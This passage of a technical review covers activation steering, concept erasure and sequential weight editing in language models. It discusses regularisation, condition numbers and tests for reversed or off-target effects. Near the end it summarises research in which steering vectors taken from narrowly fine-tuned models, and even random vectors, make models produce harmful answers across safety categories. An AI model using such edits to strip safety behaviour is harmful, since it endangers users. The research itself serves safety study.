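On free-text generation, in-distribution steering corrected more unaligned answers than a fixed strength of 1 in all six models, averaged over three datasets. The gain was between 0.08 and 0.34 on a scale where 1 means correcting every such answer. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less natural, was also slightly higher in all six models (5.96 against 5.54 in Gemma-2-2B, for example). In Llama-3.1-8B, average perplexity was 4.60 with in-distribution steering and 11.93 with a competing method that adapts its strength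 without checking the distribution.

Part of the improvement may come from stronger steering. On Gemma-2-2B, the method's strength averaged 0.12 to 0.33 over layers and tokens, compared with 0.08 for the fixed setting. Vogels and colleagues also tried a fixed strength of 1.5, which did worse overall than their method, but testing a full range of fixed strengths would make the comparison more convincing.

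Jiang and colleagues use Mahalanobis distance to train the edit itself. Their method, FLORAIN, learns a transformation that moves the outputs of one attention layer toward an ellipsoid of truthful answers. They have fewer than ten answers per question in 4,096 dimensions, too few to estimate each question's covariance, so they assume one covariance for all questions and shrink it toward its diagonal. They report that FLORAIN produces more truthful answers than several other steering methods, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of shrinkage.

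### Limits on size and the bias they cause

Capping the length of an edit is a form of ridge regularisation. Minimising uᵀΣu with dᵀu = c and a maximum length gives u ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d, where λ is zero if the uncapped edit is within the maximum and otherwise just large enough to shorten the edit to the maximum. In the two-entry example, a maximum length of 8.4 corresponds to λ = 0.1 and a maximum of 1.4 to λ = 1, with the same trade-off as in the earlier table of ridge erasers.

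The same equivalence applies to a probe, but there regularisation biases the vector's direction, and changing the steering strength cannot correct that bias.

A cap on the strength can stop the edit before the behaviour has changed enough. A cap based on examples of the target behaviour also makes it difficult to push a model beyond those examples. Someone who wants answers more cautious than any in the data, for instance, would have to relax the cap.

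Sparsity penalties limit how many entries an edit changes. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) learns a scale and a shift for each entry at many layers at once. It penalises the sum of the absolute changes and adds a second term that can remove the whole edit at a layer. After each training step, the first penalty moves every change toward zero by a fixed amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.1, a shift of 0.05 becomes 0 and a shift of 0.5 becomes 0.4.

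A sparsity penalty therefore leaves the surviving changes too small. A common remedy is to select the entries with the penalty and then refit them without it. Rodríguez and colleagues saw no improvement from refitting and left it out. Their main toxicity results include a 5.5-fold reduction in Gemma2-2B using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They obtained these results without a sparsity penalty, so the results are not evidence for this kind of regularisation. Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the activations would lead to a different edit, whereas ridge treats all rotations alike.

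### Choosing the strength of regularisation

Inverse-problem theory offers several rules for choosing λ, and a worked example helps to compare them. Take the four variances from the first table, 140 examples, and a target that depends on the four coordinates with true weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0, plus unexplained variation with variance 1. Treating the variances as known, ridge regression gives these expected values:

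| λ | Squared error on the fitting data | Length of the weight vector | Squared error on new data | Squared error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.971 | 2.79 | 1.029 | 7.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.978 | 0.79 | 1.020 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.983 | 0.62 | 1.021 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 1.002 | 0.45 | 1.033 | 0.18 |

Of these values, λ = 0.05 gives the most accurate weights. The OAS formula also gives 0.05 for this sample size, but the match is partly luck, because the formula would give the same value for any target.

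The *discrepancy principle* raises λ until the error on the fitting data equals the known noise level, on the reasoning that a closer fit would only reproduce noise. With a noise variance of 1, it selects λ of about 0.18, which is too high. Assuming a variance 2% lower, 0.98, reduces the selected λ about sevenfold, to about 0.026. At 0.97, no λ meets the criterion.

This rule suits a camera or a scanner, whose noise engineers can measure separately. In the Llama experiment, however, the probe misses birth years because the activation does not represent them perfectly in a linear form, not because they were noisy measurements. Nobody knows in advance how large that error should be.

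The *L-curve* method does not require an estimate of the noise level. It plots the length of the weight vector against the error on the fitting data, both on logarithmic scales, for many values of λ. As λ increases, the length first falls steeply while the error hardly changes, then falls slowly while the error rises. The chosen λ is the one at the corner between these two parts of the curve.

In the example, raising the regularisation strength from 0 to 0.01 reduces the length from 2.79 to 0.79 and increases the error by less than 1%, so the corner lies near 0.01. The curve is less helpful when the variances decline gradually, because the length then does too and there may be no clear corner. It also fails when the true weights along weak directions are large, because the correct vector is then long.

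*Cross-validation* fits the probe on part of the data for each λ and measures its error on the rest. It requires only enough data to split and a split that keeps related examples together. If two versions of the same prompt fall on different sides, the held-out error will be too low and the selected penalty too weak.

Its deeper limitation for editing is that it measures prediction error, which barely changes when the weights are wrong along weak directions. In the example, setting λ = 0.05 lowers the error on new data from 1.029 without regularisation to 1.021, a difference that 140 examples could not reliably detect, but it reduces the squared error in the weights by a factor of 88.

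Cross-validation also selects 0.01 over 0.05 here, but 0.01 is too little regularisation for accurate weights. When several values give almost equally good predictions, the largest is safer for steering. Even this choice can fail, because in the small transformer of Emneby and colleagues, the useless probe predicted held-out data clearly better.

The remaining option is to choose λ by directly measuring the effect of the edit, as the steering studies above generally do in some form. Postmus and Abreu searched for the apertures that gave the highest task accuracy. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r for each concept from the quality of the steered text, using threefold cross-validation over the evaluation prompts. On AxBench, this tuning raised scores by 0.14 to 0.19 over a single fixed setting, although even the fixed setting beat the other steering methods in 10 of 12 comparisons.

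Choosing a setting by its effect on behaviour requires a reliable score for that behaviour and many generated answers per candidate. If a language model assigns the score, the search will also find settings that score well only because of the model's mistakes. The score has to include side effects, or the search will favour edits that achieve the target but damage other aspects of the output. Xenos and colleagues addressed this by counting only settings at which fluency and relevance to the prompt both stayed above 85%.

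Changing λ also changes the length of the vector, so testing every candidate at the same nominal strength would partly compare their lengths. Each candidate therefore needs its own range of strengths. Ten values of λ with ten strengths each give 100 combinations per layer, and the best of 100 noisy scores will overstate the effect of the edit that produced it. A fair estimate of that effect requires prompts that were not used in the search.

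## Making many edits to the same weights

Unlike a steering vector, which can be switched off, a weight edit is permanent, and the next edit starts from the matrix it leaves behind. Researchers have found that a model can take dozens of factual corrections made this way and then collapse after a few hundred, forgetting the corrected facts and losing its general abilities. Later evidence counts against a 2024 explanation that attributed the collapse to the condition number of the edited weights. But the editing procedure inverts a different matrix, built from the layer's inputs, and small eigenvalues of that matrix can do real harm.

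### Facts as keys and values

*Locate-then-edit* methods find the layers that supply a fact and change a weight matrix there. They treat the last matrix of an MLP, W, as a store that maps *keys* to *values*. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. For the prompt "The president of the United States is", the key k is the input to W at the last token of "United States". Gradient descent finds a value v that would make the model give the new answer. The edit must add r = v − Wk to the output for k while changing the output for other keys as little as possible.

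Let the columns of K₀ be keys for the knowledge to be kept. A widely used method, MEMIT, chooses the weight change Δ that minimises

‖Δk − r‖² + β‖ΔK₀‖²,

where β sets how strongly to protect existing associations. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = r kᵀ (kkᵀ + C)⁻¹ = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k), with C = βK₀K₀ᵀ.

C is a multiple of the keys' uncentered covariance, so its inverse gives most weight to directions in which keys hardly vary. An earlier method, ROME, requires the new fact to hold exactly, which removes the 1 from the denominator. AlphaEdit instead requires the output for K₀ to stay exactly the same.

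ROME's update has the same form as the matrix Q in a LEACE eraser. With C = diag(100, 0.01) and k = (1, 0.01), the update multiplies r by the dot product of the input key with (0.5, 50) and adds the result to the output. This adds exactly r for the edited key, but increasing that key's second entry by 1 adds another 50r. As with the eraser, the update is risky for inputs that vary more in that entry than the keys in K₀ do.

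MEMIT's softer rule limits the damage. Liu and colleagues show that

‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / (2√c),

where c is the smallest eigenvalue of C. Reducing c by a factor of 100 raises this limit tenfold. Raising β lowers the limit but leaves the condition number of C unchanged, so what matters is how small the smallest eigenvalue is, not its ratio to the largest.

### The condition number of the edited weights

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, looked at the conditioning of W itself. Their argument is easiest to follow when W is square and invertible. Let W′ = W + Δ be the edited matrix, and take a stored pair with Wk = v that the edit was not meant to affect. They ask which key k′ would now retrieve the old value v. Since W′k′ = Wk, subtracting W′k from both sides gives W′(k′ − k) = −Δk, and so

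‖k′ − k‖/‖k‖ ≤ κ̂ ‖Δ‖/‖W‖, where κ̂ = ‖W‖ ‖W′⁻¹‖.

For a small edit, κ̂ is close to the condition number of W. Real MLP matrices are wider than they are tall, so the full theorem uses a pseudoinverse and has additional terms, all of which contain κ̂.

They then made up to 200 successive edits to Llama-2-7B, using ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. The condition number of W rose rapidly with all three methods because the largest singular value kept growing while the smallest hardly changed. The table gives the largest singular value of the summed updates.

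| Method | After 10 edits | After 50 edits | After 100 edits | After 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

The proposed remedy, PRUNE, compresses any singular value of the summed updates that exceeds the largest singular value of the original W. After compression, the excess grows only logarithmically. If the original maximum were 20, the version with natural logarithms would reduce a singular value of 935 to about 23.8.

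This helped with the number of edits common at the time. After 100 edits, MEMIT alone had reduced the model's general abilities almost to zero, while MEMIT with PRUNE kept them close to those of the unedited model. After 200 edits to the definitions of concepts, ROME alone retained 10% of the edits, and ROME with PRUNE retained 36%.

### Why the bound does not explain the collapse

The bound describes the inverse problem of how far a key would have to move to retrieve its old value. The model instead multiplies the same key k by the new matrix, which changes the value by Δk, a vector of length at most ‖Δ‖‖k‖. The condition number of W matters only if we divide this change by the length of the old value, and then it matters most for keys that W shrinks almost to zero.

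The largest singular value of W, ‖W‖, also cancels out of the bound. κ̂ contains ‖W‖ as a factor and the bound divides by ‖W‖, which leaves ‖W′⁻¹‖‖Δ‖. The same cancellation occurs in the theorem's other terms. A higher condition number therefore does not raise the bound in the way Ma, Wang and colleagues infer when they conclude that the 201st edit is likely to disturb the model much more than the first.

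Suppose the singular values of W range from 0.1 to 20, so its condition number is 200. For an edit of size 0.01, the bound is about 200 × 0.01/20 = 0.1. If earlier edits had raised the largest singular value to 1,000, the condition number would be 10,000, but the bound would still be 10,000 × 0.01/1,000 = 0.1. In their measurements it was the largest singular value that grew, so the bound stayed roughly constant for an edit of fixed size.

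PRUNE's success does not show that the condition number has an effect of its own, because compressing the large singular values also makes the total weight change smaller, which would by itself protect stored values. In the example with a maximum of 20, the change in output for a key along the strongest direction would fall by a factor of about 39.

### Orthogonal updates

If a high condition number caused the collapse, keeping the condition number constant should prevent the collapse. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, keep it constant by replacing W with RW, where R is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. Since (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW, the singular values stay the same, and so do the norm and the condition number. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by applying a long series of random orthogonal matrices.

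Those random matrices would have destroyed the values stored in the weight matrix. In thousands of dimensions, a random rotation R leaves a value almost perpendicular to its old direction, and R = −I reverses every value. A stable condition number therefore doesn't guarantee that the stored values are preserved.

Their editing method, MOSE, does preserve it, because it chooses R to fit the data. It minimises

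β‖RWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖RWK − V‖²,

where K and V hold the new keys and their target values. The first term protects the old associations, just as it does in MEMIT. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition: if A = [√β WK₀, WK] and B = [√β WK₀, V], and BAᵀ = UΣVᵦᵀ, then R = UVᵦᵀ.

Xu and colleagues report a 12.08% improvement in editing performance over existing methods, with 95.73% of general abilities retained. The orthogonality constraint may well contribute by limiting how far W can move, which is a simpler explanation than conditioning. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the total change to W can never exceed twice its original norm, however many edits one makes. The comparison with MEMIT doesn't isolate this effect, because MOSE also selects which layers to edit for each fact.

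Under this constraint, R cannot change the length of a value or the angle between two values, so it cannot give very different new values to two keys whose current values are nearly parallel.

The condition number can also rise without harm. Reducing the smallest singular value in the example from 0.1 to 0.0001 would multiply the condition number by 1,000 but change the output along only one direction, by less than 0.1 per unit of key length.

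### Damage to the dominant directions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more drastic example in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. They rebuilt MLP weight matrices in Llama-3-8B from only the largest singular values, which made up 5% of the total. Truncating a matrix this way makes its condition number infinite, yet the model recovered about 62.6% of its original performance on language-understanding tasks. Some of that performance must come from the rest of the network, since the residual stream carries information past the truncated matrices.

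Zhang and colleagues conclude that general abilities depend mainly on the *dominant* singular directions, those with the largest singular values. To test how fragile these directions are, they divided all the directions into ten equal groups and added random noise of the same size to one group at a time. Noise in the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while noise in the bottom three had little effect. The formula Δk predicts this if real keys lie mostly along the dominant input directions, because noise elsewhere would then barely affect the output.

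They also tested MEMIT on 2,000 edits, made in 20 rounds of 100. Performance held for about ten rounds and had almost vanished by round 20. Meanwhile, the leading singular vectors rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the originals. However, the dominant part of the matrix, taken as a whole, became sharply less similar to the original only after about round 15, when performance was already falling. A large enough update also rotates the leading singular vectors by becoming the largest component of the matrix, so the rotation may be partly due to the updates' growing size.

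Their method, REVIVE, expresses each update in terms of the original singular vectors and removes every component that reads from or writes to a dominant direction. The table shows the share of edits that succeeded after 10,000 edits on ZsRE, a set of factual questions.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| PRUNE | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 83.45% | 88.88% |
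| PRUNE with REVIVE | 56.61% | 63.08% |

PRUNE no longer helped at this scale, and adding it to REVIVE made the results worse. Restraining large singular values probably removes some of the new facts along with the damage.

REVIVE also kept the weights small. In one layer of GPT-J, the weight norm rose from 105.5 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits, but only to 163.5 with REVIVE. Its success could come from avoiding the dominant directions, from limiting the size of the updates, or from both. Shrinking unfiltered updates to the same length as REVIVE's would help separate the two explanations.

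### How fast the weights can grow

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues criticised PRUNE's analysis as static, because it considers one edit at a time and does not describe how the matrix evolves. They derived limits on the norm of W after t edits for three kinds of update:

- *History-agnostic* methods, such as plain MEMIT, ignore earlier edits. The norm can grow in proportion to t.
- *History-regularised* methods add the keys of all earlier edits to the matrix that they invert, which makes later updates smaller. The norm can grow only in proportion to log t.
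- *Batch-equivalent* editing, their own proposal, also subtracts whatever the earlier edits already add to the output for the new key. The result is the same as making all the edits at once, and the total growth stays below a constant.

Suppose, in a one-dimensional case, that every key is 1, C is 1, and each edit's target is a change of 1 relative to the original output. After 1,000 edits, the weight has grown by 500 with a history-agnostic method, by about 6.5 with a history-regularised one, and by 0.999 with the batch-equivalent one. These are worst cases. If the same fact came up again, a history-agnostic method that measures r from the current weights would target a smaller change each time.

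The limits assume that keys and residuals stay bounded, but Liu and colleagues point out that both can grow with the weights close to collapse. Larger weights then lead to larger updates, which enlarge the weights further. This feedback could explain why the largest singular value of MEMIT's summed updates jumped from 23 to 935 between 100 and 200 edits. Batch-equivalent editing can avoid the feedback by computing every key and residual from the original model.

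In tests with 10,000 single edits, history-agnostic methods typically failed within a few hundred edits, while history-regularised ones lasted for thousands. Adding PRUNE or a similar correction to a history-agnostic method delayed failure by only a few hundred edits. With history-regularised MEMIT, the weight norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as performance fell.

The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT degraded much less. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B using CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, 91.3% of the edits still worked. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000. The norm of the most affected layer rose only from 170 to 212 over the same period.

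The model could lose unrelated facts even when its weights stayed stable. The CounterFact score for keeping the original answers to unrelated prompts was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. The score was already low when the weights had changed little, so the weight norm can't fully explain the loss.

### Rounding errors in the key matrix

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of numerical error. They implemented batch-equivalent editing in three ways that give identical results in exact arithmetic, and ran each in 32-bit precision on Qwen3-8B.

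| How they computed the update | Success after 2,000 edits | Success after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Update the inverse and the weights step by step | 95.3% | 81.2% |
| Recompute the inverse, update the weights step by step | 96.9% | 88.2% |
| Recompute both from running totals | 97.6% | 91.3% |
| All edits in one batch | 97.6% | 91.3% |

Rounding alone therefore caused a loss of about ten percentage points. A single 32-bit rounding error is about 0.000006% of a number, so even 10,000 of them would add up to only 0.06% in the worst case. This comparison is crude because each step involves many operations, but it suggests that something magnified the errors. Inverting a badly conditioned key matrix would magnify them, and the condition number of W does not affect that inversion.

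### Streams of up to two million edits

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied methods that work for far more edits. These methods compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of W, normalise it using a running record of earlier gradients, and find the weight change by ridge regression. Three such methods remained stable on two models through two million edits. All three add their updates to W, so additive editing does not inevitably cause collapse.

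Later edits also worked better when the model had already received the earlier ones than when editing started halfway through the stream, the opposite of what PRUNE's argument predicts. Ma, Chen and colleagues attribute this improvement to better estimates of the gradients' mean and covariance. They prove that these estimates improve as edits accumulate, under assumptions about how slowly the gradients drift. They also found that the updates stayed bounded and that consecutive ones were nearly perpendicular, so they did not build up along one direction.

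Removing normalisation from StableEdit, the paper's own method, lowered the success rate on Mistral-7B from 78.9% to 39.13%, which the paper describes as a collapse. But the unedited model scored 39.14%, and the other four scores were also within 0.03 points of its results, so the edits without normalisation were evidently too small to affect the results. This makes the test weaker evidence for normalisation than it appears. Repeating the comparison at a higher learning rate would show whether normalisation prevents damage as well as setting a useful step size.

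StableEdit whitens the gradients, so it has to invert the square root of their covariance matrix, which is distinct from both W and the key covariance. Its condition number fell during the early edits and then levelled off, but with Qwen2.5-7B it rose again temporarily at around 400,000 edits. StableEdit remained stable, while UltraEdit, a similar method, deteriorated sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits. UltraEdit ended with 62.7% of edits successful, compared with 69.2% for StableEdit.

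Amplification by the inverse covariance cannot explain UltraEdit's decline, because UltraEdit never inverts the full covariance. It only divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's standard deviation. StableEdit does invert the covariance, but with a floor on the eigenvalues. The facts in this stream came from successive periods of changes to Wikidata. A shift over time in the kind of facts could have both raised the condition number and harmed UltraEdit, without the higher condition number causing the harm.

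## Testing an edit for reversed and off-target effects

An edit can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) first reported this problem systematically in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. For several of the behaviours they studied, the steering vector moved the model the wrong way on almost half of the inputs. Earlier work had mostly reported averages, which hide such reversals.

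Five tests can show whether an edit has reversed or off-target effects. In order of increasing effort, they are refitting the direction on new data, varying the steering strength while recording the effect on each input, comparing the edit with edits along random directions, checking unrelated tasks, and checking inputs unlike the fitting data. Failing any of these tests can also point to ill-conditioning, although other faults often produce similar failures.

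### Refitting the direction on new data

Split the training pairs into two halves with nothing in common, fit a direction on each, and measure the angle between the two. For a mean-difference vector, suppose each pair's activation difference is the true direction plus an independent deviation spread over many dimensions. Let r be the average squared length of the deviations divided by the squared length of the true direction. With n pairs in each half, the cosine similarity between the two fits should be about

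1/(1 + r/n).

If r is 24, for instance, the cosine between two fits should be 0.91 when each uses 250 pairs and 0.98 when each uses 1,000.

A low cosine between the two fits means that the estimate is noisy, but a noisy estimate isn't necessarily ill-conditioned. If the method inverts a covariance matrix, ill-conditioning would make the fits differ mainly along low-variance directions. Adding a small ridge constant would then make the fits more similar while hardly changing their predictions. For a mean difference, ill-conditioning would mean that subtracting two nearly equal averages has magnified their errors.

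*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering vectors fitted on 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those fitted on 200 to 500 had cosines above 0.99. Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors fitted on random subsets, 25 of each size, with one fitted on all 500 pairs. For most of the 36 datasets, the average cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

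The thesis's figures overstate the agreement, because the 500 pairs include the subset. Under the same assumptions as the formula above, a cosine of 0.95 between the subset and the full set corresponds to an r of about 24. With that r, vectors from two separate samples of 150 would have a cosine of only 0.86. The main experiments used 250 pairs, so most of their vectors would have a cosine of at least 0.91 with a vector from a separate sample of the same size. Sampling noise on this scale is unlikely to reverse the effect on a third of the inputs.

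Two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by 14% of their length, so applying both to the same test inputs is a useful check. If the same inputs reverse under both vectors, sampling noise is not the cause. If different inputs reverse, the network must be greatly amplifying the small difference between the vectors, which would suggest ill-conditioning in the later layers.

### Varying the strength and recording every input

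Let f(λ) be the behaviour score for one input at steering strength λ. Measuring it at both positive and negative strengths makes it possible to split the response into two parts:

- the odd part, (f(λ) − f(−λ))/2, which changes sign when the vector does
- the even part, (f(λ) + f(−λ))/2 − f(0), which does not.

For an input with f(λ) = 0.5λ − 0.2λ², steering raises the score by 0.3 at strength 1 and lowers it by 0.3 at strength 3. The odd part, 0.5λ, is positive at both strengths, so the vector points the right way for this input and the even part, −0.2λ², causes the reversal. A negative odd part at small strengths would mean the vector points the wrong way. High gain appears as a steep curve near zero, and strong curvature appears as an even part that soon outgrows the odd part.

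Tan and colleagues tested 40 multiple-choice datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Their score was the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They measured it at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and called its slope *steerability*. For the hardest datasets to steer, the slopes for individual inputs often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero.

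When the range of strengths is symmetric around zero, a second-order term does not change the slope of the fitted line. The negative slopes therefore cannot come from the second-order curvature that sharp removal is meant to reduce. Unless third-order or higher terms were large, the vectors pointed the wrong way for those inputs.

The format of the questions partly caused the variation between inputs. Some datasets were easier to steer when the intended answer was labelled A, others when it was B, and "Yes" and "No" had a similar effect. This explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

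The two clusters could arise if the vector has a small component along the direction that separates A from B. Suppose the vector raises the score by 0.2 through the concept itself and also raises the logit of B relative to A by 0.5. The score then rises by 0.7 when B is the intended answer and falls by 0.3 when A is. The effect is reversed on half of the inputs, although its average is positive.

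Tan and colleagues balanced the labels in the training data, which should cancel most of this component. If the remainder came from chance, refitting on new data would sometimes favour A and sometimes B, and ill-conditioned subtraction would be a reasonable diagnosis. If every refit favoured the same letter, the bias would be systematic.

Braun and colleagues studied 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. They counted an input as reversed if steering at a strength of 1 lowered its score relative to no steering. About a third of all inputs reversed, and the rate ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

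They also built vectors from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour built from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they steered about equally well on average. This is evidence against the idea that small errors in direction ruin a steering vector. However, the vectors may share a small component that produces most of the effect, and an error in that component could still matter.

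### Comparing with random directions

The next test adds random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, at the same layer and token positions. A vector with no consistent effect will raise the score on about half of the inputs and lower it on the other half, so the 50% reversal rate in Braun and colleagues' worst dataset is what an irrelevant vector would produce. A vector that consistently lowered the score would have a reversal rate well above 50%.

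If the effects on individual inputs are normally distributed, a reversal rate of one third means the average effect is 0.43 standard deviations above zero, and a rate of 3% means it is 1.9 standard deviations above zero. These conversions don't apply to the datasets with two clusters.

Random vectors also help to explain off-target damage. If many of them do as much damage as the steering vector, the model is generally sensitive to edits of that length. If only the steering vector does that much damage, it either lies along a high-gain direction or contains something relevant to the damaged behaviour. Random vectors usually miss the directions of highest gain, so measuring the gain along the steering vector can help to distinguish these two explanations.

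Uniformly random vectors are a weak control in one respect, because most of their length lies along directions in which activations hardly vary. A second control is the difference between the activations of two unrelated prompts, rescaled to the length of the steering vector.

In an experiment described earlier, random vectors left most refusals intact at moderate strength. However, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues (2025) in which random vectors made models more likely to follow harmful requests. Without a random-vector control, a rise in harmful answers is therefore weak evidence about what a particular vector represents.

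### Checking unrelated tasks

Cao and colleagues found serious off-target effects from a vector built for a narrow task. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the differences between their activations. They added the resulting vector to the original model at a strength of 3, throughout the prompt and for the first few tokens of the answer.

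The steered model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, including malware, economic harm and disinformation, while the original model almost never did. Steering with vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers. The effect appeared in several other models, though its severity varied greatly with model size and layer.

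Cao and colleagues conclude that steering generally caused more severe misalignment than fine-tuning. But steering at a strength of 3 moves the activations at the edited layers three times as far as fine-tuning did on average. A comparison at a strength of 1 would be fairer, though fine-tuning also changes layers that the steering vector does not.

Ill-conditioned estimation is an unlikely explanation, because the vector is an average over thousands of prompts, each paired with itself, and computing it requires no matrix inversion. Four different training sets produced similar harm, which suggests that narrow fine-tuning shifts something that many harmful behaviours share. If so, the four vectors should have a sizeable common component, and removing it should reduce the harm. High gain could still contribute, which is another reason to test random vectors.

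Harmful answers became more common as the vector's strength increased. At higher strengths the text degenerated, and the measured rate fell because only coherent answers were counted. A test at a single high strength could therefore make a dangerous vector look safe.

### Measuring the collateral damage of erasure

The equivalent test for an eraser is to check whether the model still handles the concepts it should keep. COAST estimates collateral damage from the covariance of the activations, but measuring the model's outputs is more direct.

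Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six methods this way on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wrote 5,056 prompts that combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials, such as "a small red wooden car", and generated four images for each. The table shows how often an image classifier found the requested concept.

| Method | Concepts to erase | Concepts to keep |
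|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

Every method damaged concepts it was supposed to preserve, especially those most similar to the erased concept. For example, erasing "red car" also affected red buses. Attributes sometimes moved to the wrong object. After "couch" was erased, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

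UCE solves for new attention weights in one step, using a formula that inverts a matrix. ESD fine-tunes the model by gradient descent, without inverting a matrix, but did more damage than UCE. Collateral damage on this scale therefore doesn't require an ill-conditioned inverse. The two methods differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much an inverse contributes to the damage in methods that use one.

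### Checking inputs unlike the fitting data

An eraser can make large changes to inputs that vary more along low-variance directions than its fitting data did. One test is to compare the average length of the part the eraser subtracts on the fitting data and on the new inputs. If this length grows much more than the activations do, and a small ridge constant prevents the growth, the eraser's ill-conditioning matters for those inputs.

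LEACE has passed at least one demanding test on new data. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) used it in *The Medium Is Not the Message* to remove information about a document's source or language from text embeddings, the vectors that search systems compare to find similar documents. One task was to take a summary of a Swiss court case and find its counterpart in another language. The table shows how often the correct match ranked first with the E5-large model.

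| Languages | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| German and Italian | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| German and French | 30.0% | 85.2% |
| French and Italian | 83.1% | 98.3% |

Fan and colleagues fitted these erasers on the same collections that they searched. To check for harm on other data, they fitted one eraser on congressional bills and newspapers and another on two sources of court summaries, then applied both erasers to standard benchmarks. With two embedding models, they found no loss in average performance on legal retrieval, news retrieval or eight tests of sentence similarity.

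These results suggest that high magnification is not inevitable in practice, but the conditions were fairly favourable. Each eraser had to separate only two sources, so it removed a single direction. The benchmarks also covered law and news, as the fitting data did, so they may not have included texts that vary much more than that data along the weak directions.

Removing the labels of dozens of news sources, many with only a few articles, did not improve retrieval, however. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing language information with LEACE gave mixed results.

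Removing principal components instead of using LEACE strongly degraded benchmark performance. This removal is an orthogonal projection, which cannot lengthen any vector, so the degradation must have come from deleting useful information.

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on unfamiliar prompts, which they made by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on ordinary prompts usually worked on these too. The rank correlation between steerability in the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Average steerability fell, however, particularly for Qwen. Vectors transferred slightly better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem for users, who often want a behaviour the model does not already show.

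### Whether correlated concepts explain the damage

More data reduces the noise in an estimate, but it does not remove a true correlation between concepts. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) created such correlations deliberately. They added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. They then trained an image classifier to recognise blond hair.

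Removing the timestamp direction from the activations was meant to stop the classifier from using it as a shortcut. The removal helped only slightly on images with a timestamp and significantly reduced accuracy on clean images. The direction was a rescaled mean difference, so calculating it required no matrix inversion.

A simple model shows how correlation alone could cause this. Suppose the timestamp, the box and blond hair each add a unit vector to the activation, and the three vectors are perpendicular. The mean difference for the timestamp then includes 0.4 of the box vector, since boxes appear in 50% of photographs with a timestamp and 10% of the rest. If 15% of all photographs show blond people, about 93% of those with a timestamp do, compared with 10% of those without, so the mean difference also includes about 0.84 of the hair vector.

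This puts the estimated direction 43 degrees away from the timestamp's vector, no matter how many images the researchers collect. Removing the estimated direction also removes some of the information about hair that the classifier needs.

Refitting twice, once with more data of the same kind and once with balanced data, can help show whether an error comes from correlation in the data or from noise. More data of the same kind reduces an error due to noise but leaves one due to correlation unchanged. Balancing the data, so that timestamps are equally common with and without blond hair or a box, corrects an error due to correlation. If a small ridge constant fixes the problem without balancing, ill-conditioning is the more likely cause.

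Erogullari and colleagues adjusted the directions of all 42 labelled concepts together, penalizing pairs that were not perpendicular. Removing the new timestamp direction worked well on clean and altered images. But when the penalty was too large, the directions became perpendicular and no longer detected their concepts.

### How correlation can lead to ill-conditioning

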